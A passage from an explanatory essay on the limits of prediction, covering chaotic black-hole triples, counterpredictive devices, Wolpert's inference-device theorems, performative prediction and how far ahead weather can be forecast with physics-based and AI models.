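| Massive black holes | 30% | 77% |
| Stars | 33% | 68% |
| Asteroids | 37% | 62% |
| Dust grains | 49% | 48% |

The distant star would shift the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres, far more than a Planck length. A forecaster would therefore have to account for billions of ordinary stars before quantum effects became the main obstacle. These forecasts also span very long periods, since even the most chaotic black-hole triples take a few million years to magnify a Planck-length difference to their own size.

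Another objection is that nobody has shown that the Planck length is the smallest meaningful distance. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014), an earlier version of the argument, takes this idea from string theory and some theories of quantum gravity. But the argument may not need this assumption. Albrecht and Phillips's formula, applied to one of these black holes over the roughly 42,000 years it takes to cross the system, gives an uncertainty of about 10<sup>−29</sup> metres. This is about a million times the Planck length, if the uncertainty principle applies to a black hole as it does to a billiard ball.

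Some three-body systems remain predictable despite microscopic disturbances. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations of a single body approaching a pair. In about 37% of the starting arrangements, the outcome varied smoothly with the starting point, so nearby starts usually ended with the same body escaping. Further simulations zoomed in on an apparently chaotic region until neighbouring starts differed by less than a hundredth of a Planck length. They still found regular patches, within which a microscopic disturbance does not change which body escapes.

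### Whether the missing digits exist

Gisin argues that even classical physics leaves the future undetermined. In the doubling map, the billionth binary digit of the starting number eventually determines which half of the range the resulting number lies in. Physicists usually assume that this digit has a value from the start, even if nobody can measure it. Gisin thinks it acquires a value only as time passes.

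His reason is that storing information takes up space, so a finite volume can hold only a finite amount. Almost every real number has an endless series of digits with no pattern, which amounts to infinite information. The position of a marble's centre therefore cannot correspond exactly to such a number. If the starting state contains only finitely many digits, a chaotic system soon uses them up, and its later behaviour is truly random even though its equations are deterministic.

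Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, replies that this confuses a physical quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil has one length, but the number for that length is different in centimetres and inches. Determinism requires only that the pencil has a definite length, not that it contains an endless string of digits. Kwok leaves open whether a definite length would itself contain infinite information.

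Gisin acknowledges that his version of classical mechanics makes exactly the same predictions as the usual one. In *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths* (2024), he accepts that classical physics allows either reading and relies on quantum experiments as evidence that nature is indeterministic. The choice makes no difference to a forecaster, because nobody can measure the distant digits either way.

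## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

Even a world without chaos or quantum chance would contain events that some forecasters could not predict correctly. Every real forecaster is part of the world it forecasts, so its predictions can affect the events they describe. A prediction can therefore make itself false, however good the data behind it. How much this limit matters in practice depends on how often people learn of forecasts and how strongly they react.

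### A machine that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes what she calls a counterpredictive device, a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. The device needs no free will or randomness. A few lines of code could do the same thing by outputting 1 when given 0 and 0 when given 1.

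Now suppose that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the box has to enter its own prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to two equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the box's action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the box is built so that *A* = not-*P*. Together these give

*P* = not-*P*,

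which has no solution.

The box is still easy to predict for anyone who does not have to enter the prediction into it. Suppose the forecaster enters 0 whenever it can find no consistent answer. The box will then output 1, and everyone, including the forecaster, can work this out beforehand. The forecaster could write "1" on a hidden piece of paper, and that prediction would be correct. But if the forecaster entered 1 into the box, the box would output 0.

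### The dispute over human choices

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics a machine could not fully predict its own future. One of his arguments was that a machine cannot completely describe itself, because the description would have to include the act of describing. Another, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof, was that a machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers find these arguments weak. They say the first depends on how much a machine can store, and that a designer could get round the second by having the machine print a predictable error message whenever it received such a question.

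Donald MacKay applied the problem to people in 1960. Suppose a scientist predicts someone's next choice from the state of that person's brain. If the person hears the prediction and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist used, so the calculation may no longer apply.

Michael Scriven argued in the 1960s that some human choices are unpredictable even if nobody reveals the prediction. He imagined an "avoider" who wants above all not to be predicted and who has the same data as the predictor. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the prediction and does something else.

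Scriven assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, saw no reason to accept this. Each has to work out the other's calculations as part of its own. Suppose each therefore needs at least one more step than the other can do. If the avoider can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs at least 1,001, but then the avoider needs at least 1,002, so they can't both finish, however many steps each can do. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

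Scriven's argument would therefore give a person little protection against a superintelligence that kept its predictions secret, because the person could not repeat its calculations. The person could still let a quantum device make the choice, which, as Lewis and Richardson point out, makes the choice exactly as unpredictable as the device. But that protection comes from chance, which the predictor cannot remove by calculation, and not from Scriven's argument.

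Rummens and Cuypers reply that calculation speed stops mattering once the predictor has to reveal its answer at a fixed time before the choice. They also consider a predictor fast enough to wait until the avoider has no time left to react. It would be right, but only by predicting an event that was about to happen anyway.

### Why the device does not refute determinism

If the past fixes the future, a forecaster who knew the whole past should be able to deduce what the box will do. But any prediction the forecaster enters into the box will be wrong. Izolda Takács concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. The conclusion holds if the term includes the claim that some physical predictor could foresee everything, but not if it means only that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every later time. In that case, an observer outside the universe could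 still predict both what the forecaster will enter and how the box will respond.

Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe can ever know its complete state. In Newton's physics, even a very long list of past events does not settle what happens next, because something missing from the list, such as an unknown planet, could change the outcome. Relativity strengthens the argument because no information travels faster than light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so if the sun flared five minutes ago, nobody here can know about it for another three minutes. Similarly, a forecaster can never know everything that will influence a later event.

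This explains why no part of the universe could have the knowledge that Laplace imagined, but the box is a problem even for a forecaster with much more modest aims. Someone could shield the box from outside influences, learn its wiring completely and still be unable to enter a correct prediction. Ismael's other explanation, which fits this case better, is that every causal route from the past to the box's action passes through the prediction, so the forecaster cannot work out the action without first settling what it will predict. More computing power does not help, and Ismael notes that even a solution to the halting problem would not, because the system could take the result of any calculation as another input and act contrary to it.

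### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves a more general limit that does not need a contrary machine. It represents a forecaster as an "inference device", a pair of functions defined on all possible histories of a universe. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it faces, and the conclusion function gives its answer, yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?"

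The table adapts Wolpert's smallest example to a weather forecast. The universe has only three possible histories.

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | Clear |
| b | 2 | No | Clear |
| c | 1 | No | Cloudy |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Will the sky be clear?", since the device answers yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "Will the sky be cloudy?", because in the only history with that setup, the sky is clear and the device answers no. The device therefore infers the state of the sky. This definition of inference is generous because it counts even answers that are right by accident, so a device that fails it would also fail any stricter one.

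No device can infer everything. For example, no device can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it has wrongly predicted that its answer would be no. If it answers no, it has wrongly denied that its answer would be no. In Wolpert's terms, to answer correctly the device would need a setup in which its conclusion is yes exactly when its conclusion is no.

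Adding a second device to handle the question the first cannot answer correctly does not solve the problem, because the two devices and whatever chooses between them form a larger device with its own such question. The proof does not depend on time. It also applies to devices that observe the present or remember the past, because any of them can be asked about its own answer.

Wolpert's second theorem shows that two independent devices cannot each infer the other's answer. Devices are independent if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, A and B, could infer each other's answers. A would then have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will B answer yes?", and B would have one that guarantees a correct answer to "Will A answer no?" Because the devices are independent, both setups can occur together. A's answer would then have to be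 the same as B's, and B's would have to be the opposite of A's, which is impossible. Therefore, in any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others.

### How little the theorems rule out

Wolpert's first theorem rules out a device guaranteed to be right about everything, but it does not lower accuracy on most questions. A device could correctly answer a million questions about comets, storms and elections and fail only on the one about its own answer. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that this kind of limit "always seemed pretty obvious to me", and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. He still thought it useful to spell out the assumptions formally.

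The second theorem becomes much weaker if the devices are allowed some errors. Suppose Alice sometimes has to say whether Bob will answer yes and sometimes whether he will answer no, and Bob has to do the same for her. When one question is about a yes and the other is about a no, the questions conflict, and exactly one of the two answers must be wrong. If conflicts occur in 4% of histories, weighted by probability, and Alice and Bob share the errors equally, each is right 98% of the time. Wolpert shows that both can come as close as we like to perfect accuracy if conflicts are rare enough.

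The limit is stricter if independent, fair coin flips decide which question each device faces. The questions then conflict half the time, so if Alice and Bob share the errors equally, each is right 75% of the time. On Wolpert's scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, each scores ½, and he proves that the product of their scores cannot exceed ¼ in this case. Two rival superintelligences could not both have error-free models of each other, but the theorems don't rule out that each could predict most of what the other did.

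### Public forecasts that still come true

Ismael notes that forecasters can ignore their own influence when they predict the tides, but often not when they predict people. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because people would act on a forecast that had enough authority and change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how three economists answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied published price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner or to the underdog. They showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction and publish a forecast that comes true.

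Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome *f*(*p*), also between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point of *f*. Because the outcome stays between 0 and 1, the gap *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when it is 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for at least one forecast, which comes true when published.

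For example, suppose an analyst publishes the chance that a young company will survive the year. Investors trust the analyst, so a higher forecast brings the company more money. Its actual chance of survival becomes

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If the analyst published a forecast of 50%, the company would have a 55% chance, so the forecast would be too low, while a forecast of 80% would be too high because it would give the company a 70% chance. An accurate forecast *p* must equal the chance it produces, so *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6, or 60%.

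A forecast can also be correct even when people react against it. Suppose drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy, and the share who use it is 0.9 − 0.8*p* when the forecast share is *p*. A forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The argument fails if the reaction has a sudden jump. Suppose every driver takes the road if the forecast is below 50%, and none does if it is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% leads to an outcome of 100%, and any other leads to 0%, so no forecast comes true. Together, these drivers behave like Ismael's box. People in real crowds have different habits and thresholds, which usually makes the total response smoother, but rules with a fixed cut-off can produce jumps.

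The 1954 argument shows that a true forecast exists, but not what it is. A superintelligence that knew *f* could solve the equation instantly. To learn *f*, it would need data on how people react to forecasts, and there might be no data on how they would react to a forecast nobody has published yet.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in predictive models that influence their own data. A bank might predict that a borrower is likely to default and charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general way to describe such cases. Let Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) be the average error of a model θ on the data that appear when a model φ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data do not depend on φ.

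A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ produces:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)) for every other model θ′.

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model itself would produce:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

In the company example, a forecast of 60% is stable but does not get the best Brier score. It is stable because 60% of companies with that forecast survive, so someone who checks the results will see no reason to change it.

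| Published forecast | Actual chance of survival | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The analyst would get the best score by publishing 100%, although the company would then have only an 80% chance of surviving. The false forecast scores better because it makes survival more likely and so leaves less uncertainty about the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues find a similar gap in a model of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads rises with the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five that the forecast rises. The stable forecast is then 75%, but the best-scoring one is about 83%. A good score on public forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than the same score on forecasts that nobody saw.

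Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce never give a reason to change them. A forecaster may have to publish a different forecast to find out whether it would score better.

### When repeated correction settles down

Forecasters who do not know how people will react can still correct their forecasts after each round. If the analyst publishes a 50% survival rate for one group of companies, about 55% survive. If the analyst then publishes 55% for the next group, 57.5% survive, and publishing 57.5% for the group after that leads to 58.75%. Each correction halves the distance from the stable forecast of 60%, so after ten corrections it has fallen from 10 percentage points to about 0.01.

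Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process, which they call repeated risk minimization, converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of that curve. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the company forecast, scored by squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, which is why the distance halves.

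Correction can fail even if a stable forecast exists. Suppose that when the forecast is *p*, the share of drivers who use a road is 1 − *p*. A forecast of 50% would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 20% will see 80% of drivers use the road, publish 80%, see 20%, and alternate between the two forever. With the sudden jump at 50%, the published forecasts would alternate between 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues also show that correction can fail under some measures of error even if people react very slightly.

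Later work removed the need for a smooth reaction, but it requires the forecaster to choose some forecasts at random. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) points out that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off, so the reaction jumps at that point. He proves that a forecaster who randomizes can still learn to make calibrated forecasts, meaning roughly that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The proof covers any reaction that depends only on the case and its forecast. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of past cases, so 100 times as many cases make it ten times smaller.

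In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is 1 percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point lower if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast can therefore match the event's actual chance. But a forecaster can publish 50% half the time and a figure just above 50% the other half. The event then happens about 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% after the second, so the forecasts are right on average, and a test that groups nearly equal forecasts together will find almost no error.

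These forecasts are calibrated but almost useless. Their Brier score is about 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, and they explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always published 0% would get a much better score of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict people who react to its forecasts.

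### Secret forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished these public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. Suppose the young company would have a 50% chance of surviving if the analyst published nothing. A forecast of 50% would then be correct if the analyst kept it secret, but publishing it would raise the chance to 55%. The forecast of 60% is correct only if the analyst publishes it.

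Even a secret forecast can change the outcome if the forecaster acts on it. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, the higher rate makes default more likely, even if the borrower never learns of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts what a visitor will like and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A trader who buys shares based on a secret forecast can also move the share price.

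A forecaster that acts on its predictions must also predict the effects of its own actions. Ismael gives the example of a robot trying to avoid moving objects. To predict whether one will hit it, the robot must take into account its own movements, which depend on what it decides. It can make that decision and then predict what will follow, whereas an outside observer would have to work out what the robot will decide. A superintelligence could likewise choose its own plans and predict their effects, although it would still have to predict how people would respond.

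## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of whether computing power or data limits prediction first. Meteorologists know the main physical laws, observe the atmosphere with satellites, balloons and ground stations, run some of the world's fastest computers, and learn within days whether their forecasts were right. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best forecasts had become useful about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier.

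Meteorologists usually judge whether a forecast is useful by its anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from normal conditions with the real departures. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Meteorologists treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value, and usually calculate the correlation for pressure patterns about 5.5 kilometres up, which show the large weather systems.

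### Where the two-week limit came from

The idea that forecasts fail after about two weeks goes back to the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), the report of a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Researchers had run early computer models of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states and watched the difference grow. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes how the panel derived a limit from these runs. In the most realistic model, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error that starts at an eighth of the size that makes a forecast useless reaches that size after three doublings, or 15 days. The panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

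Results from other models differed. In one model, errors grew slowly for a month before doubling every six or seven days, but the panel thought the model's motion was too regular to resemble real weather. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a first-hand account from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes a run whose errors levelled off only after three to four weeks. The modellers told their colleagues "with caution" that they had found a theoretical limit.

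*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve. Both are reasonable extrapolations from early results, not laws of physics.

### What physics-based models estimate

Zhang and colleagues made a much more detailed estimate with the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They ran the model ten times from each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, with slightly different starting states. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and in the other by a tenth as much. Every run used the same model, so the spread between runs came only from the starting states.

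In the middle latitudes, runs that started with present-day uncertainty took 10 to 12 days to differ from each other as much as randomly chosen weather. Runs that started with a tenth of that uncertainty took 14 to 15 days. The anomaly correlation with the real weather fell to 0.6 after about 10 days in the first set and 13 to 15 days in the second. Cutting the starting error tenfold therefore extends the forecast by up to five days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 20% cut would add one day and a 50% cut would add two.

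Improving the starting data still further would add almost nothing. The spread in their runs closely followed the equation

dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε),

where ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum. The term *a*ε is the exponential growth of errors in large weather systems. The constant *b* represents errors that spread upwards from small features such as thunderstorms, however accurate the starting data. While the error is well below its maximum, the time it takes to grow from ε<sub>0</sub> to ε is about

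*T* = (1/*a*) ln[(*a*ε + *b*)/(*a*ε<sub>0</sub> + *b*)].

Because *b* is positive, *T* can never exceed (1/*a*) ln(1 + *a*ε/*b*), a finite limit of the kind that Lorenz proposed. If *b* were zero, the formula for *T* would be the ordinary horizon formula for chaos, which has no such limit. Using the values that fitted their runs, Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the starting error to one part in ten billion would add only hours or even minutes to the gain from the tenfold cut.

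The limit is shorter for smaller weather features. Forecasts lose all skill within 3 days for features less than 200 kilometres across, within 5 days for those under 400 kilometres, and within 10 days for those under 1,000 kilometres. These results come from only two periods, and they assume that errors grow in the model as they would in the real atmosphere. A single pair of runs using a different model with a 3-kilometre grid showed similar error growth.

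In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested a German physics-based model, ICON, over a wider range of starting errors, from the present level down to a thousandth of it. Forecasts reached steadily further ahead as the error shrank to about a tenth of its present size, but further reductions added less and less. According to Selz and Craig, the smallest errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours in places with storms and heavy rain. Waves and outflowing air then carry the errors outwards until they reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

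Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, list several longer estimates. The table compares them with the others.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selz and Craig | Time until the spread between runs reaches a quarter of its maximum | 12–13 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Time until the spread stops growing, from a tenth of present error | 14–15 days |
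| Earlier storm-resolving models, listed by Vonich and Hakim | Time until errors stop growing | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Earlier work on groups of forecasts, listed by Vonich and Hakim | Skill when forecasters average out random errors | Up to about 23 days |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful forecast. A forecaster who accepts larger errors, or who wants only the average of many runs, can predict the same atmosphere further ahead.

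### How good forecasts are now

AI models have changed how meteorologists make forecasts more than how far ahead they can forecast. Models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, and repeat this step to produce longer forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In its tests, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported for the best physics-based model.

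In an earlier experiment, an 80,000-fold difference in computing made almost no difference to the accuracy of three-day forecasts of high-altitude winds. Selz and Craig (2023) ran the forecasts from one date in June 2021 with Pangu-Weather and two versions of ICON. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour), while the 20-kilometre version of ICON took 2,900 and the 2.5-kilometre version took 1.3 million. The typical wind error after three days was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, and Pangu-Weather's was marginally the lowest. The comparison was only a check that the models worked, and a finer grid might still have improved forecasts of local storms.

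*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models now rival physics-based ones for forecasts of up to about a month, judged by the probabilities they give. But the AI models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states. They can also do worse on record-breaking extremes, because their training data contain nothing similar.

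Some slow patterns remain predictable for weeks. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of rain and wind that moves eastwards around the tropics. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model could predict its own simulated oscillation for about 20 days, and that a full forecasting system could do so for about 40. These are estimates of what might be possible with a perfect model, not records of real forecasts. A forecaster who knows the state of the oscillation can still say little about whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon.

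### Starting states tuned with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They asked whether GraphCast could forecast much further ahead if given a better starting state. They used the weather that followed to find such states.

They began with the reanalysis for a given date and let GraphCast forecast two days ahead. They compared the forecast with the real weather at every six-hour step and combined the squared errors into one number, *L*. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect *L*. They then adjusted all the values, roughly ten million of them, to reduce it:

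new state = old state − η × (slope of *L* at the old state),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. They repeated this up to 100 times, extended the forecast by three days, and tuned the state again. They continued until the forecast covered 14 days.

Vonich and Hakim did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, or 732 cases. Ten days ahead, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the original reanalysis, so typical errors were about 63% smaller. Squared error fell in every case, by between 77% and 91%.

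They then tuned 61 of the cases over 32 days. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as the ordinary ones were on day 5. Their anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and they remained measurably better than the ordinary forecasts for 33 days. Tuning over this longer period required 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors in the usual 32-bit arithmetic limited the gains beyond 14 days.

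Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 tuned states to Pangu-Weather to test whether the states were closer to the real atmosphere or merely suited GraphCast. The tuning reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error most on day 4, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts became worse. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather has a finer grid and uses only one of the two starting times that GraphCast needs. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the tuning partly corrected the reanalysis and partly compensated for GraphCast's errors.

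### Why hindsight is not a forecast

These results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states, but not that anyone could find those states in advance. Tuning the starting state for a 32-day forecast requires data on the weather during those 32 days, which a real forecaster does not have when the forecast starts.

The doubling map shows why the difference matters. Suppose the true starting number is 0.3, but an unforeseeable push adds 0.01 at the first step. A forecaster who knows the starting number perfectly will soon be wrong, but someone who adjusts the starting number afterwards can choose 0.305 and match every later step exactly.

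| Step | Forecast from the true start | What happens | Forecast from the tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The tuned number is further from the truth than the original one, and it works only because it contains information about the push. A tuned state of the atmosphere could similarly make up for the effects of a thunderstorm that formed a week later. If so, an accurate forecast from that state would not mean that the weather had been predictable.

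Vonich and Hakim have some evidence that their changes are more than this. The changes are about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that the reanalysis underestimates part of this flow. A forecaster could apply the average change in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim applied it alone, it reduced the squared error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Most of the gain came from changes specific to each date, which had little in common with those for dates a few days later.

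Those changes would be extremely difficult to find by measurement. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states, the difference doubled about once a day from the third day onwards. At that rate, it would double 24 times between day 3 and day 27, growing by a factor of about 17 million. To keep a forecast useful for 27 days, forecasters might therefore have to match the tuned state almost perfectly, which would take far more accuracy than any weather instrument has.

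### Why AI models lack the butterfly effect

Vonich and Hakim suggest another explanation for their results. Small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the real atmosphere would be predictable for longer than physics-based models indicate. GraphCast can test this only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere, and there is good evidence that they do not.

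Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by a thousandth of present-day uncertainty. In the 2.5-kilometre version of ICON, the energy of such differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this. In some models, including Pangu-Weather, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that forecasts could extend indefinitely as measurements improved. In others, including GraphCast, errors grew quickly at first, but from numerical noise spread across the globe. For two models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

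Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals developed rapid error growth like that of the real equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

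Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions without simulating them, so it avoids the errors those motions amplify. In the Lorenz 96 system, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the coarse network than in the true equations, so the network made the system look far more predictable than it was.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shortened, small errors grew more like they do in ICON, and the length of the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

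This drop may have another cause. A two-day forecast takes two steps with the 24-hour network and 48 with the 1-hour network, and each step can add an error. In *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Kieu (2024) found that a simple AI model forecast much better when it jumped directly to the target time than when it took many small steps. Selz and Craig also note that Pangu-Weather's designers intended the short steps only to fill gaps between longer ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect, because its errors do not always grow fastest where it rains and it produces too much small-scale variation. The Lorenz 96 tests are better evidence for their explanation, because some of those networks differed only in whether they were given the fast variables.

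They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one could usefully reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days in the past. This should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time. A calculation that runs backwards has to magnify those differences and soon breaks down. The network's success is further evidence that it had learned a smoother, more reversible system than the real one.

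### What this means for the 30-day claim

GraphCast's training data are coarse too, so the slow growth of small errors in the model is weak evidence of how errors grow in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, not another GraphCast run. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined all forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should have given a good forecast for a month. But a tuned starting state can match a path that random pushes have altered, as the doubling map shows, so their result is compatible with a two-week limit.

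Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question and cite Vonich and Hakim for the opposing view. The physics-based estimates seem better supported, because those models simulate the storms through which small errors spread. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that physics-based models also have faults, and that an AI model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one.

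Vonich and Hakim suggest running their tuned states in a physics-based model. If its forecasts also improved greatly, that would be good evidence that the states were closer to the real atmosphere. The strongest evidence would be a method that found such states using only observations available at the time and then produced useful day-by-day forecasts three or four weeks ahead.

For now, AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does little harm to everyday forecasts. Today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly in the big weather systems, and AI models reproduce that growth fairly well. According to Selz, the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle only after forecasters had cut the starting error to 10–20% of its present size.

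### What a hypercomputer would change

A hypercomputer, which could complete any calculation instantly, would remove the errors caused by limited computing. Present models divide the air into boxes kilometres across and use rough formulas for anything smaller, such as individual clouds. In Selz's experiments, making the grid eight times finer required about 450 times as much computing. At that rate, shrinking the boxes from 2.5 kilometres to one metre would require roughly ten billion times as much. A hypercomputer could use boxes that small or smaller, and would not need most of the rough formulas.

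It could also make better use of existing observations. For example, it could test every possible starting state against all the satellite, balloon and ground measurements, then run forward every state that fitted them. This would give the best probabilities that the data allow. It might even settle the dispute over the 30 days. Without knowing the real state of the air, researchers could run two simulations of an atmosphere with all its small eddies, starting from nearly identical states, and see how long they took to diverge.

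A superintelligence would probably extend ordinary forecasts by a few days. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which assumed a perfect model, today's errors in the starting conditions were enough to remove all forecast skill after 10 to 12 days. Better analysis of existing observations might reduce those errors, and halving them would add about two days. Nobody knows how much they can be reduced without new measurements. Forecasts of slow patterns and of probabilities several weeks ahead might improve more, because the effects of flaws in the model have longer to build up.

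A hypercomputer would not add weather stations, balloons or satellites, so the small eddies and clouds that the present network misses would stay unknown. If measurement errors were independent, reducing the error tenfold by averaging would take about a hundred times as many measurements. Even that would extend forecasts only to about 15 days, if the physics-based estimates are right. Tuning each starting state for Vonich and Hakim's month-long forecasts took only about four hours on a single graphics chip, but it also required a record of the following month's weather.

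## Why recessions and markets resist forecasting

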